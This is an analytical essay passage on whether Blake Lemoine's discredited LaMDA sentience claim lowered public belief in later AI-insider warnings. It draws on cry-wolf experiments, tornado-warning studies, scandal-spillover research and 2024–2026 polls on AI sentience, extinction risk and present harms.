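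The formula is more useful as an argument against the idea that fading distrust explains Coxon's success. If fading distrust alone had raised an insider's audience from 1 million in February to 115 million in September, the discount would have had to be above 99 percent when Sharma resigned and zero when Coxon did. Lemoine's reputation cannot have changed that much in seven months. Nearly all of the rise must have come from other causes, such as the escaped models, the mathematics, the colleagues who spoke up, or luck.

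The cases available to examine are also a biased sample. Hinton was famous, the signatories of 2024 had famous supporters, and Coxon had colleagues who vouched for him when people were already afraid of AI. Any lasting damage would show most clearly among insiders who had none of these advantages, but few people outside their companies would have heard of them.

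## Whether one discredited warning lowers belief in the next

The discounting view depends on the claim that people who think one warning was false are less willing to believe the next. Researchers have tested this claim in studies involving electric shocks, icy roads and tornadoes. They looked for a false-alarm effect, also called the cry-wolf effect, which is a fall in belief in a warning, or response to it, after earlier warnings proved wrong.

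In these studies, a single source gives all the warnings, whereas Lemoine and the later insiders were different people. A false-alarm effect alone would have hurt only Lemoine's credibility, so the discounting view also requires spillover, in which discrediting one speaker makes listeners trust others they see as the same kind less.

### Experiments with shocks and icy roads

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz collected an early series of experiments in *Cry Wolf* (1984). His volunteers received three successive warnings before an electric shock was due. In the basic version, they had three minutes to protect themselves, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz reported fairly strong and reliable false-alarm effects. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), Bliss gave 138 students alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. Bliss's later experiments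 found that people respond to alarms in proportion to how likely they think the danger is. This is a sensible way to treat an unreliable alarm and requires no prejudice against the source.

In the most detailed experiment, from the University of Washington, LeClerc (2014, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*) asked students to manage a road maintenance company through 60 winter nights. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting paid on average whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20 percent. Most students also got advice from a computer aid, and LeClerc varied how readily it recommended salting. He recruited 388 students and analysed 354, excluding those who gave wild temperature estimates or salted every night.

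The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights. In the table, trust is an average rating on a scale from 1 to 6. Compliance compares the students' choices with those of students who had no advice, so 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

| Chance of a freeze at which the aid advised salt | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Trust | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
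| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, a journal article by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), reports an experiment in which students whose aid gave 38 false alarms trusted it less and followed its advice less than students whose aid gave 29. The groups did the same task with the same weather, so the false alarms are a good explanation for the difference. The news release, carried by InsuranceNewsNet as *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, describes the effect as moderate and quotes the researchers calling false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings.

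Cutting the false alarms from 29 to 18 made no significant difference. Compliance fell again with only eight false alarms, perhaps because the aid now missed most of the freezes.

Telling students the probability of a freeze helped more than reducing false alarms did. Students who saw the probability alongside the advice rated their trust at 2.74 on average, against 2.49 for those who saw only the advice, and they also followed the advice more. Lemoine sounded certain, whereas Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put a probability on human extinction. If the result carries over to AI warnings, a speaker who gives a probability, as Hubinger did, should lose less trust when the predicted harm doesn't occur.

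An earlier LeClerc experiment with the same task gives more support to the discounting view. Trust did not recover among students who received inaccurate forecasts first and accurate ones afterwards. Lemoine was the first AI insider many people heard of, so his claim may have reduced trust in later warnings more than its share of all insider warnings would suggest. But the students had received a long run of inaccurate forecasts from the same source, not a single discredited claim.

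### Tornado warnings

Forecasters have a practical reason to care about false alarms, since about three in four American tornado warnings are false. They measure the problem with the false-alarm ratio:

false-alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + warnings that came true)

The false-alarm ratio differs from place to place, so researchers can test whether casualties differ with it. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analysed American tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much places typically differ, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent.

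Those effects are large, but deaths measure belief only indirectly. Black and Ashley (2011) point out in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings* that Simmons and Sutter had no direct evidence that false alarms made warnings less credible. Black and Ashley's maps suggest another possible explanation. Parts of the South have many more warnings than reported tornadoes. Many tornadoes there strike at night, among hills and forests, where nobody sees them, so some of the "false" warnings may have been correct. Night tornadoes are also deadlier, because people are asleep. Darkness could therefore raise both the recorded false-alarm ratio and the death toll, and so explain the link between them if the analysis did not fully account for it.

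For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of 17 American counties between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of a tornado or a warning, and asked what they had done in response. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. When the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the estimated odds of taking any action were about 18 percent lower, and the estimated odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39 percent lower.

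The residents did not seem to know how often their warnings were false. Nearly 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, although the true ratio in most of the counties was over 50 percent. Their ratings did not predict whether they had taken action. Trainor and colleagues suggest that false alarms may influence behaviour even when people misjudge how common they are, but they urge caution about the result. Only 11 percent of the households they tried completed an interview, and the sample overrepresented women, white people and people over 65.

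Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, looked for the same pattern in a larger sample and did not find it. In summer 2016 they ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states. The false-alarm ratio in respondents' counties averaged about 87 percent. Respondents estimated it at 39 percent, and their estimates did not correlate with the true ratios. The true ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a past warning.

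Unexpectedly, people who thought there had been more false alarms were more likely to say they had protected themselves. Lim and colleagues found this puzzling. One possible reason is that people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take shelter more often. People who took shelter unnecessarily also have more reason to remember the false alarm than people who did nothing.

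Survey respondents also said how a false alarm would affect their response to the next warning. About 58 percent agreed that they would be more likely to listen and follow directions, 44 percent that they would be more critical, and 55 percent that they would look for more information before acting. A person can do all of these, since someone who has lost a little trust in one source may check a second and still take shelter.

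### Why the results differ

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement between the two surveys, because the margins of error that Lim and colleagues report rule out a fall in protective action as steep as the one Trainor and colleagues estimated. The region may be part of the reason. Almost everyone in the Southeast gets frequent false alarms (about 30 percent of the respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false), and people there may have grown used to them. The two teams also asked different questions. Trainor's interviewers asked about one recent event, whereas the online respondents recalled an older one and predicted their own reactions, which makes it easier for people to describe themselves as prudent.

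The laboratory differs from both in what people learn about each warning. LeClerc's students found out every time whether the road had frozen, and lost play money when they had salted it unnecessarily. The National Weather Service has no system for telling the public that a warning was false. Residents have to judge for themselves, and they disagree about what counts as a false alarm. In the telephone interviews, 41 percent described one as a reasonable prediction that did not come true, and 35 percent as an alarm without good cause, sometimes even a lie. A false warning presumably harms the forecaster's reputation more among people who hold the second view.

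These studies suggest that many false alarms from one source can probably make people respond less to that source, at least when they see each failure and bear the consequences. The size of the effect outside the laboratory is uncertain. Lim and colleagues note that false-alarm ratios and demographics together explain less than 20 percent of the variation in whether people act.

Lemoine's claim had few of the features that make a false alarm lower belief in later warnings. He gave one widely heard warning, and Black and Ashley cite research suggesting that an isolated false alarm may do no harm. Believing him did not require the public to do anything, such as evacuate, that later proved unnecessary. People also did not see the warning fail for themselves, as a town does when a predicted tornado does not arrive. They judged the sentience claim false because experts told them so.

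The experts also explained that Lemoine had gone wrong by asking leading questions and taking fluent text as a sign of a mind. Their explanation may have limited the damage. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing from University College London's Warning Research Centre, says agencies can reduce scepticism by being open about their warnings. LeClerc cites research on car warning systems that linked tolerance of false alarms to being able to recognise their cause. A driver who knows that rain triggers a sensor's false alarms can still trust it in dry weather. Likewise, readers who know what fooled Lemoine can still trust engineers about other things.

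### Spillover from one person to another

The closest research to Lemoine's case is about politicians. In *Scandals and the Public's Trust in Politicians*, Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless (1992) had some participants in Germany recall politicians from a recent scandal before judging how trustworthy politicians are. Those participants trusted politicians in general less than participants who had not first recalled the scandal. But recalling the scandal raised participants' trust in particular politicians who had no part in it.

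The two psychologists explained both results by how people use the example. When people judge politicians as a group, they picture the group and include the disgraced politician, because he is fresh in memory and belongs to it. This makes the group look worse. Psychologists call this assimilation, because the judgment moves towards the example. When people judge another politician by name, they cannot include the disgraced one in their picture of that person. They compare the two instead, and almost anyone looks honest by comparison. This is called contrast, because the judgment moves away from the example.

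If people judge AI insiders as they judge politicians, a reminder of Lemoine should lower trust in "people who work at AI companies" but raise trust in Geoffrey Hinton. The discounting view predicts that the reminder would lower trust in Hinton too. CNN nearly created the conditions for the contrast effect in 2023, when its report on Hinton's departure mentioned the engineer who had made the sentience claim. If that effect holds, a poll could accurately show less trust in insiders in general even while a famous insider is received with more trust.

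The effect is harder to predict for an unknown insider. Many people first heard of Coxon as "an Anthropic researcher", and readers who know nothing else about a person have to judge them by their group. Assimilation seems likelier in that case, but Schwarz and Bless asked about politicians their participants could recognise, so their results don't show whether it happens with unknown insiders. If it does, Lemoine's reputation would hurt the least-known insiders most.

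Marketing research shows more clearly when discredit spreads. *When Will a Brand Scandal Spill Over, and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Michelle Roehm and Alice Tybout, 2006) reports experiments on how a scandal at one company affects opinions of its competitors. The scandal spread more readily when the guilty brand was typical of its product category, and when the competitor was similar to it in the attribute involved in the scandal. A scandal over the meat at a well-known burger chain should therefore hurt another burger chain more than it hurts a pizza restaurant.

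Lemoine had a typical job at Google, but his priesthood and the lawyer for LaMDA were unusual. News stories dwelt on these details, which made him memorable but a poor example of a Google engineer. His claim was also about an unusual subject. By Roehm and Tybout's reasoning, his discredit should most reduce belief in another engineer who says a chatbot has feelings. It should have less effect on belief in one who says a future system might escape control, and hardly any on belief in one who says managers skipped a safety test.

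How typical Lemoine seemed also depended on which other AI insiders people had heard of. In 2022 many readers couldn't name another, so they had nobody to compare him with. Someone who had read about Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon by late 2026 would have found him much less typical.

Roehm and Tybout also found that a denial helped a competitor when the scandal had already spread to it. When the scandal had not spread, the denial backfired, presumably because it suggested a connection that customers had not made. An insider who begins by denying any similarity to the engineer who claimed LaMDA was sentient risks suggesting the comparison in the same way.

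### A worked example

Suppose a listener thinks AI insiders are right eight times in ten, and holds this opinion as firmly as if she had seen ten cases, eight of them right. Then she hears a false claim. How far her trust should fall depends on how much she thinks the claim tells her about AI insiders, which a weight *w* between 0 and 1 can represent:

trust = 8 ÷ (10 + w)

If she regards Lemoine as an ordinary AI insider, she counts his claim in full and her trust falls to 8/11, about 73 percent. If she thinks he is only partly comparable, she might count it at half weight, and her trust falls to 8/10.5, about 76 percent. If she puts him in a separate class, such as people fooled by chatbots, her trust in AI insiders stays at 80 percent. The table adds two listeners who also start at 80 percent, one who holds that belief less firmly and one who holds it more firmly.

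| How she counts the false claim | Opinion worth 5 cases | Worth 10 cases | Worth 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full (w = 1) | 67% | 73% | 79% |
| At half weight (w = 0.5) | 73% | 76% | 80% |
| In a separate class (w = 0) | 80% | 80% | 80% |

All three listeners hear the same claim and agree that it was false. Whether a listener then believes later insiders less depends first on how she classifies the claim, and then on how firm her opinion was. The claim would also count less against later insiders if she doubted that it was false. Someone who thinks that nobody can tell whether a machine is sentient, for example, may not count Lemoine as wrong.

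By this arithmetic, the loss is easy to repair. The listener with ten cases needs four correct warnings in a row to return to 80 percent (12 out of 15) after counting Lemoine's claim in full. Real people may be less forgiving, as LeClerc's students were when their first forecasts were bad.

A fall in trust from 80 to 73 percent may not change what the listener does, either. In the road-salting task, salting was worthwhile whenever the probability of a freeze was above 20 percent, because a freeze cost five times as much as the salt. If insiders warn of harm far greater than the cost of a precaution, a listener who trusts them at 73 percent has almost as much reason to act as before. The loss of trust could matter more for a costly measure, such as halting AI development, or for a listener who was already close to ignoring the warnings.

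The arithmetic doesn't show how much weight real audiences gave to Lemoine. Breznitz, LeClerc and the tornado researchers studied warnings from a single source, and the spillover experiments were about politicians and brands, so none of them measured that weight for AI insiders.

### Why Gebru's dismissal is not a false alarm

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen. Gebru's dispute with Google did not show that any of the warnings in "Stochastic Parrots" were wrong. Even Jeff Dean's complaint about missing research was not a claim that the problems did not exist.

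A listener who accepts Dean's account may decide that Gebru described her exit unfairly. That is a reason to be careful with her claims about how Google treated her, and perhaps with similar claims from other former employees, but not to doubt an engineer's report of a failed test. A listener who accepts Gebru's account may even trust insiders more, since Google tried to withdraw a paper that reviewers then accepted.

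Her case therefore adds nothing to the count of false warnings in the worked example. If the listener with ten cases thinks "Stochastic Parrots" was right, it counts as a success and on its own would raise the listener's trust to 9/11, or about 82 percent. If the listener also counts Lemoine in full against AI insiders, that trust ends at 9/12, or 75 percent.

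## Whether the harm alleged decides who is believed

If the public is divided over AI in the same way as specialists, surveys should find one group that worries about bias, jobs and privacy but little about extinction, and another with the opposite priorities. Each group should also trust the insiders who share its fears. Pollsters have asked much more about the fears than about the insiders.

### Beliefs about AI sentience

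*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 582 AI researchers with papers at leading conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults. It was conducted in May 2024, two years after the LaMDA affair. The questions were about "subjective experience", defined as experiencing the world from a single point of view, with examples such as seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain. The term covers both consciousness and sentience.

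| Median estimate of the chance | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system has subjective experience now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| One will by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| One will by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| None ever will | 10% | 25% |

The average estimates for 2024 were 12 percent among researchers and 16 percent among the public, much higher than the medians because a minority in each group gave high figures.

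Most of the public therefore agreed with the experts of 2022 that existing systems felt nothing. But those experts had often ridiculed the whole idea of machine sentience, which neither the public nor the researchers of 2024 considered silly. The typical American gave a 30 percent chance that a machine would have experiences within ten years.

The public also doesn't seem to have learned the experts' main lesson, that fluent language doesn't prove a system has a mind. Most of the American adults thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task on the list that a majority of the AI researchers thought required it.

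A second survey found the public more dismissive than the specialists. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 76 practitioners in universities and industry and 212 members of the public. Respondents answered the question "Do you think that AI is capable of thinking and being conscious?" on a scale from 1 (the firmest no) to 5. The practitioners averaged 2.22 and the public 1.44. Asked whether an AI would ever need protections similar to human rights, the practitioners averaged 2.29 and the public 1.75.

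This sample is much weaker than the one from 2024. Loakman and Lin recruited volunteers through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people trade survey answers. Most lived in Europe, and 30 percent of the "public" worked in technology. The question also combines two things, so someone who believes that AI can think but feels nothing has no good answer. If practitioners hold that opinion more often than other people do, it could explain their higher score.

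Neither survey can show that people doubt AI sentience because of what experts said about Lemoine. Each questioned people once, two or three years after the affair, and compared specialists with the public, not people who had heard of him with people who had not. By then millions had used ChatGPT and could form their own opinions. The doubt may also be older than the affair. Dreksler and colleagues cite earlier surveys, the oldest from 2021, which they say found that people were sceptical about sentience in current systems but did not rule it out in later ones.

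### Extinction, misuse and autonomous agents

The other two kinds of harm get a very different response. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat). The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 points (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026).

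Quinnipiac also asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it. Fifty-two percent chose humans, and 33 percent chose AI agents.

The question does not separate present harms from extinction, so this result is not evidence that respondents put present harms first. Human misuse of AI includes a terrorist designing a virus that could kill millions, and autonomous action by AI includes an agent deleting a company's files, which is a present harm. Biased software fits neither option well, because nobody needs to intend the bias.

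CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from 18 September, reported that most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac's 33 percent does not contradict this, because respondents who feared both misuse and autonomous agents had to pick one.

Forced choices like this make the public look more divided than it is. When pollsters ask about two concerns separately, simple arithmetic gives the smallest possible overlap:

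minimum share giving both answers = first share + second share − 100%

Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. About 80 percent said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the workforce, so at least 60 percent must have wanted both. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver they interviewed, for example, worries mainly that self-driving trucks will take his job, but he also brought up the film *Terminator* and said that people relate to it.

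The number of people who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the question asked. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, asked registered voters whether extinction was likely. A Politico poll described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) offered several levels of risk.

| Source | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Answer | Share |
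|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | The risk that AI destroys humanity is significant or almost certain | 37% |
| The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | The risk is at least moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |

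Both September polls followed Jacob Coxon's resignation and the week when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, so respondents may have been unusually anxious that month.

Many people who fear extinction from AI do not treat it as urgent. In Jain's poll, 25 percent of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues, and about 2 percent thought it likely and ranked AI that high. Voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than everyone else to rank AI as a top issue (about 7 percent against 5 or 6 percent, by these rounded figures). Only 6 percent of all voters ranked AI that high, and most of them must have had other harms in mind.

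In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more reliably when campaign messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their results are useful for choosing a message, but don't show whether people would believe an insider who delivered it.

### Fear of a harm and trust in the messenger

A person can fear extinction because of a film, a chatbot or a friend, without believing anyone who works in AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of Americans were concerned about human survival, but only 24 percent had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. Another 29 percent had not so much trust, and 45 percent had none at all. Since these last two groups make up 74 percent, at least 47 percent of Americans must have distrusted the leaders while sharing a fear that several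 of them had voiced that month.

The Politico poll comes closer to measuring whether people believe a messenger. About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing, which is roughly Timnit Gebru's position. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concluded that the public largely believes what the leaders say, but respondents were judging only the leaders' sincerity. Someone can think an executive is sincere but wrong, or sincere and right but unfit to be in charge of the technology.

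Gebru, Lemoine and Coxon never led AI companies, so these results apply to them only indirectly. Distrust of executives could make people more likely to believe an insider who has quit and accuses them, or it could extend to everyone they have paid. A question about "the leaders of AI companies" also prompts people to think of the most notorious ones, so the answers may be harsher than people's opinions of individual leaders, as Schwarz and Bless found with politicians.

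Dreksler and colleagues asked whose expertise would matter in deciding whether an AI system has subjective experience. The three highest-rated groups were technical AI researchers, neuroscientists and psychologists, and AI ethics researchers. Most of the public rated all three as very or extremely important. If Lemoine's claim had led Americans to ignore AI engineers, the effect should have been strongest on this subject, yet two years later they still wanted technical researchers to help judge it. They also valued ethics researchers, so they did not have to take sides in the specialists' dispute. The result is limited, though, because people can respect a profession's expertise and still disbelieve one employee who makes a startling claim.

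Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and also measured their regard for science. The measure combined trust in scientific knowledge, willingness to let scientists take part in public decisions, and confidence that science and technology do good. Among people with low regard for science, 53 percent put AI's risk to society in the top two of five levels, compared with 48 percent of people with high regard. If the public got its fear of AI mainly from trusting researchers, people with high regard for science should be the more worried group. But people who doubt that technology does good will tend to call any technology risky, which could account for some of the gap. Eom and colleagues also note that the parties differ over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind, even though they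 hardly differ over AI's risks.

### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Gebru, Whittaker and others have argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in February, May and June 2024, with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants in total. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

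They assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one subject, which was AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

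The extinction headlines did raise fear of extinction. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines' effects on ratings of immediate harms appear below, with *p*-values, adjusted for the number of tests, in brackets. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

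| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The distraction argument predicts negative numbers, but only one number in the table is negative. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, a result that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 repeated the measurement with more people and found a small rise. Its unadjusted *p*-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one in Study 2. The only clear effect in the table is an increase in Study 1, so reading about extinction may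 even make people a little more worried about AI in general.

Participants in the third study also started out thinking that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and that immediate harms were more likely. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they occurred.

Polling from 2026 fits these findings. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll, even though the risk of extinction from AI had filled the news in the meantime. Opposition to a new data centre in one's own community rose from 65 to 72 percent over the same months. Other news may have kept everyday worries high, so these polls offer only loose support.

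Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. Readers can take on a second worry without giving up the first, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open how extinction talk affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Much of what Gebru and Whittaker complained about was this institutional distraction.

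The experiments suggest that Coxon's warning would not make the public care less about biased software. But they varied the harm and not the speaker, so they don't show whether people who believe Coxon become less willing to believe Gebru.

### Party, gender, education and age

If concern about the two kinds of harm split along party lines, Democrats would worry more about one and Republicans more about the other. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results by party for several present concerns, from a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. The first five rows show how many expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years. The last row comes from the Politico poll and compares people who voted for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in 2024, groups that don't exactly match Democrats and Republicans.

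| Concern | All | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data security | 69% | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| Jobs | 58% | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Accuracy of news and information | 51% | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| Environment | 48% | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | 70% (Harris) | 60% (Trump) | 10 |

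Democrats were more worried about every harm in the poll. The partisan gap over extinction was about as large as the gaps over privacy and children's safety, and smaller than those over jobs and the environment, issues that have long divided the parties. Most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, even though Trump called the idea a hoax while the poll was under way.

The parties disagree more about what to do. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. A year earlier, Eom and colleagues had found almost no party difference in perceived risk to society, with 49 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans choosing one of the top two risk levels. The parties may have moved apart since then, but saying AI is developing "too fast" is also a more political judgment than saying it is risky.

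Perceived risk differed little by gender or education. Eom and colleagues found that 51 percent of women and 45 percent of men chose one of the top two levels of risk, as did 48 or 49 percent of people at every level of education. Education made more difference to support for industry funding of AI research, which was 61 percent among graduates and 39 percent among people with no more than a high-school education. In an April 2026 Fox News poll of voters, 60 percent of women without a college degree had an unfavourable view of AI, compared with 54 percent of all voters. These questions were about AI in general, so the answers don't show whether men and women, or graduates and others, fear different harms.

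Age mattered more than gender or education. Fifty-seven percent of people aged 18 to 25 rated AI's risk to society in the top two levels, against 44 percent of those over 64. In the Annenberg survey, 67 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to harm the environment, nearly twice the share among people aged 65 and over.

### Where the division lies

Specialists can quarrel even over a result they agree on. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, accepted Hoes and Gilardi's finding, which suits people who worry about extinction. But its writer was furious that Hoes had announced the finding on social media with the phrase "sci-fi doom", which the writer took as a sign of bias against those people.

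The surveys show no such hostility among the public. People do distinguish the two kinds of harm. Hoes and Gilardi found that ratings of the extinction items tended to rise and fall together, while ratings of the immediate harms formed a separate cluster. But this does not mean that the public is divided into opposing groups, and most Americans want the government both to keep AI under control and to protect workers. The split over present harms and extinction is therefore mainly among specialists.

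The public does seem especially skeptical of the claim that existing chatbots have feelings. Few people believed it in 2024 or 2025, whereas large majorities in 2026 took a threat to human survival seriously. An engineer who made Lemoine's claim would probably still meet more disbelief than one who warned about misuse or loss of control, because of the claim itself. These polls did not measure whether people who fear different harms also trust different insiders.
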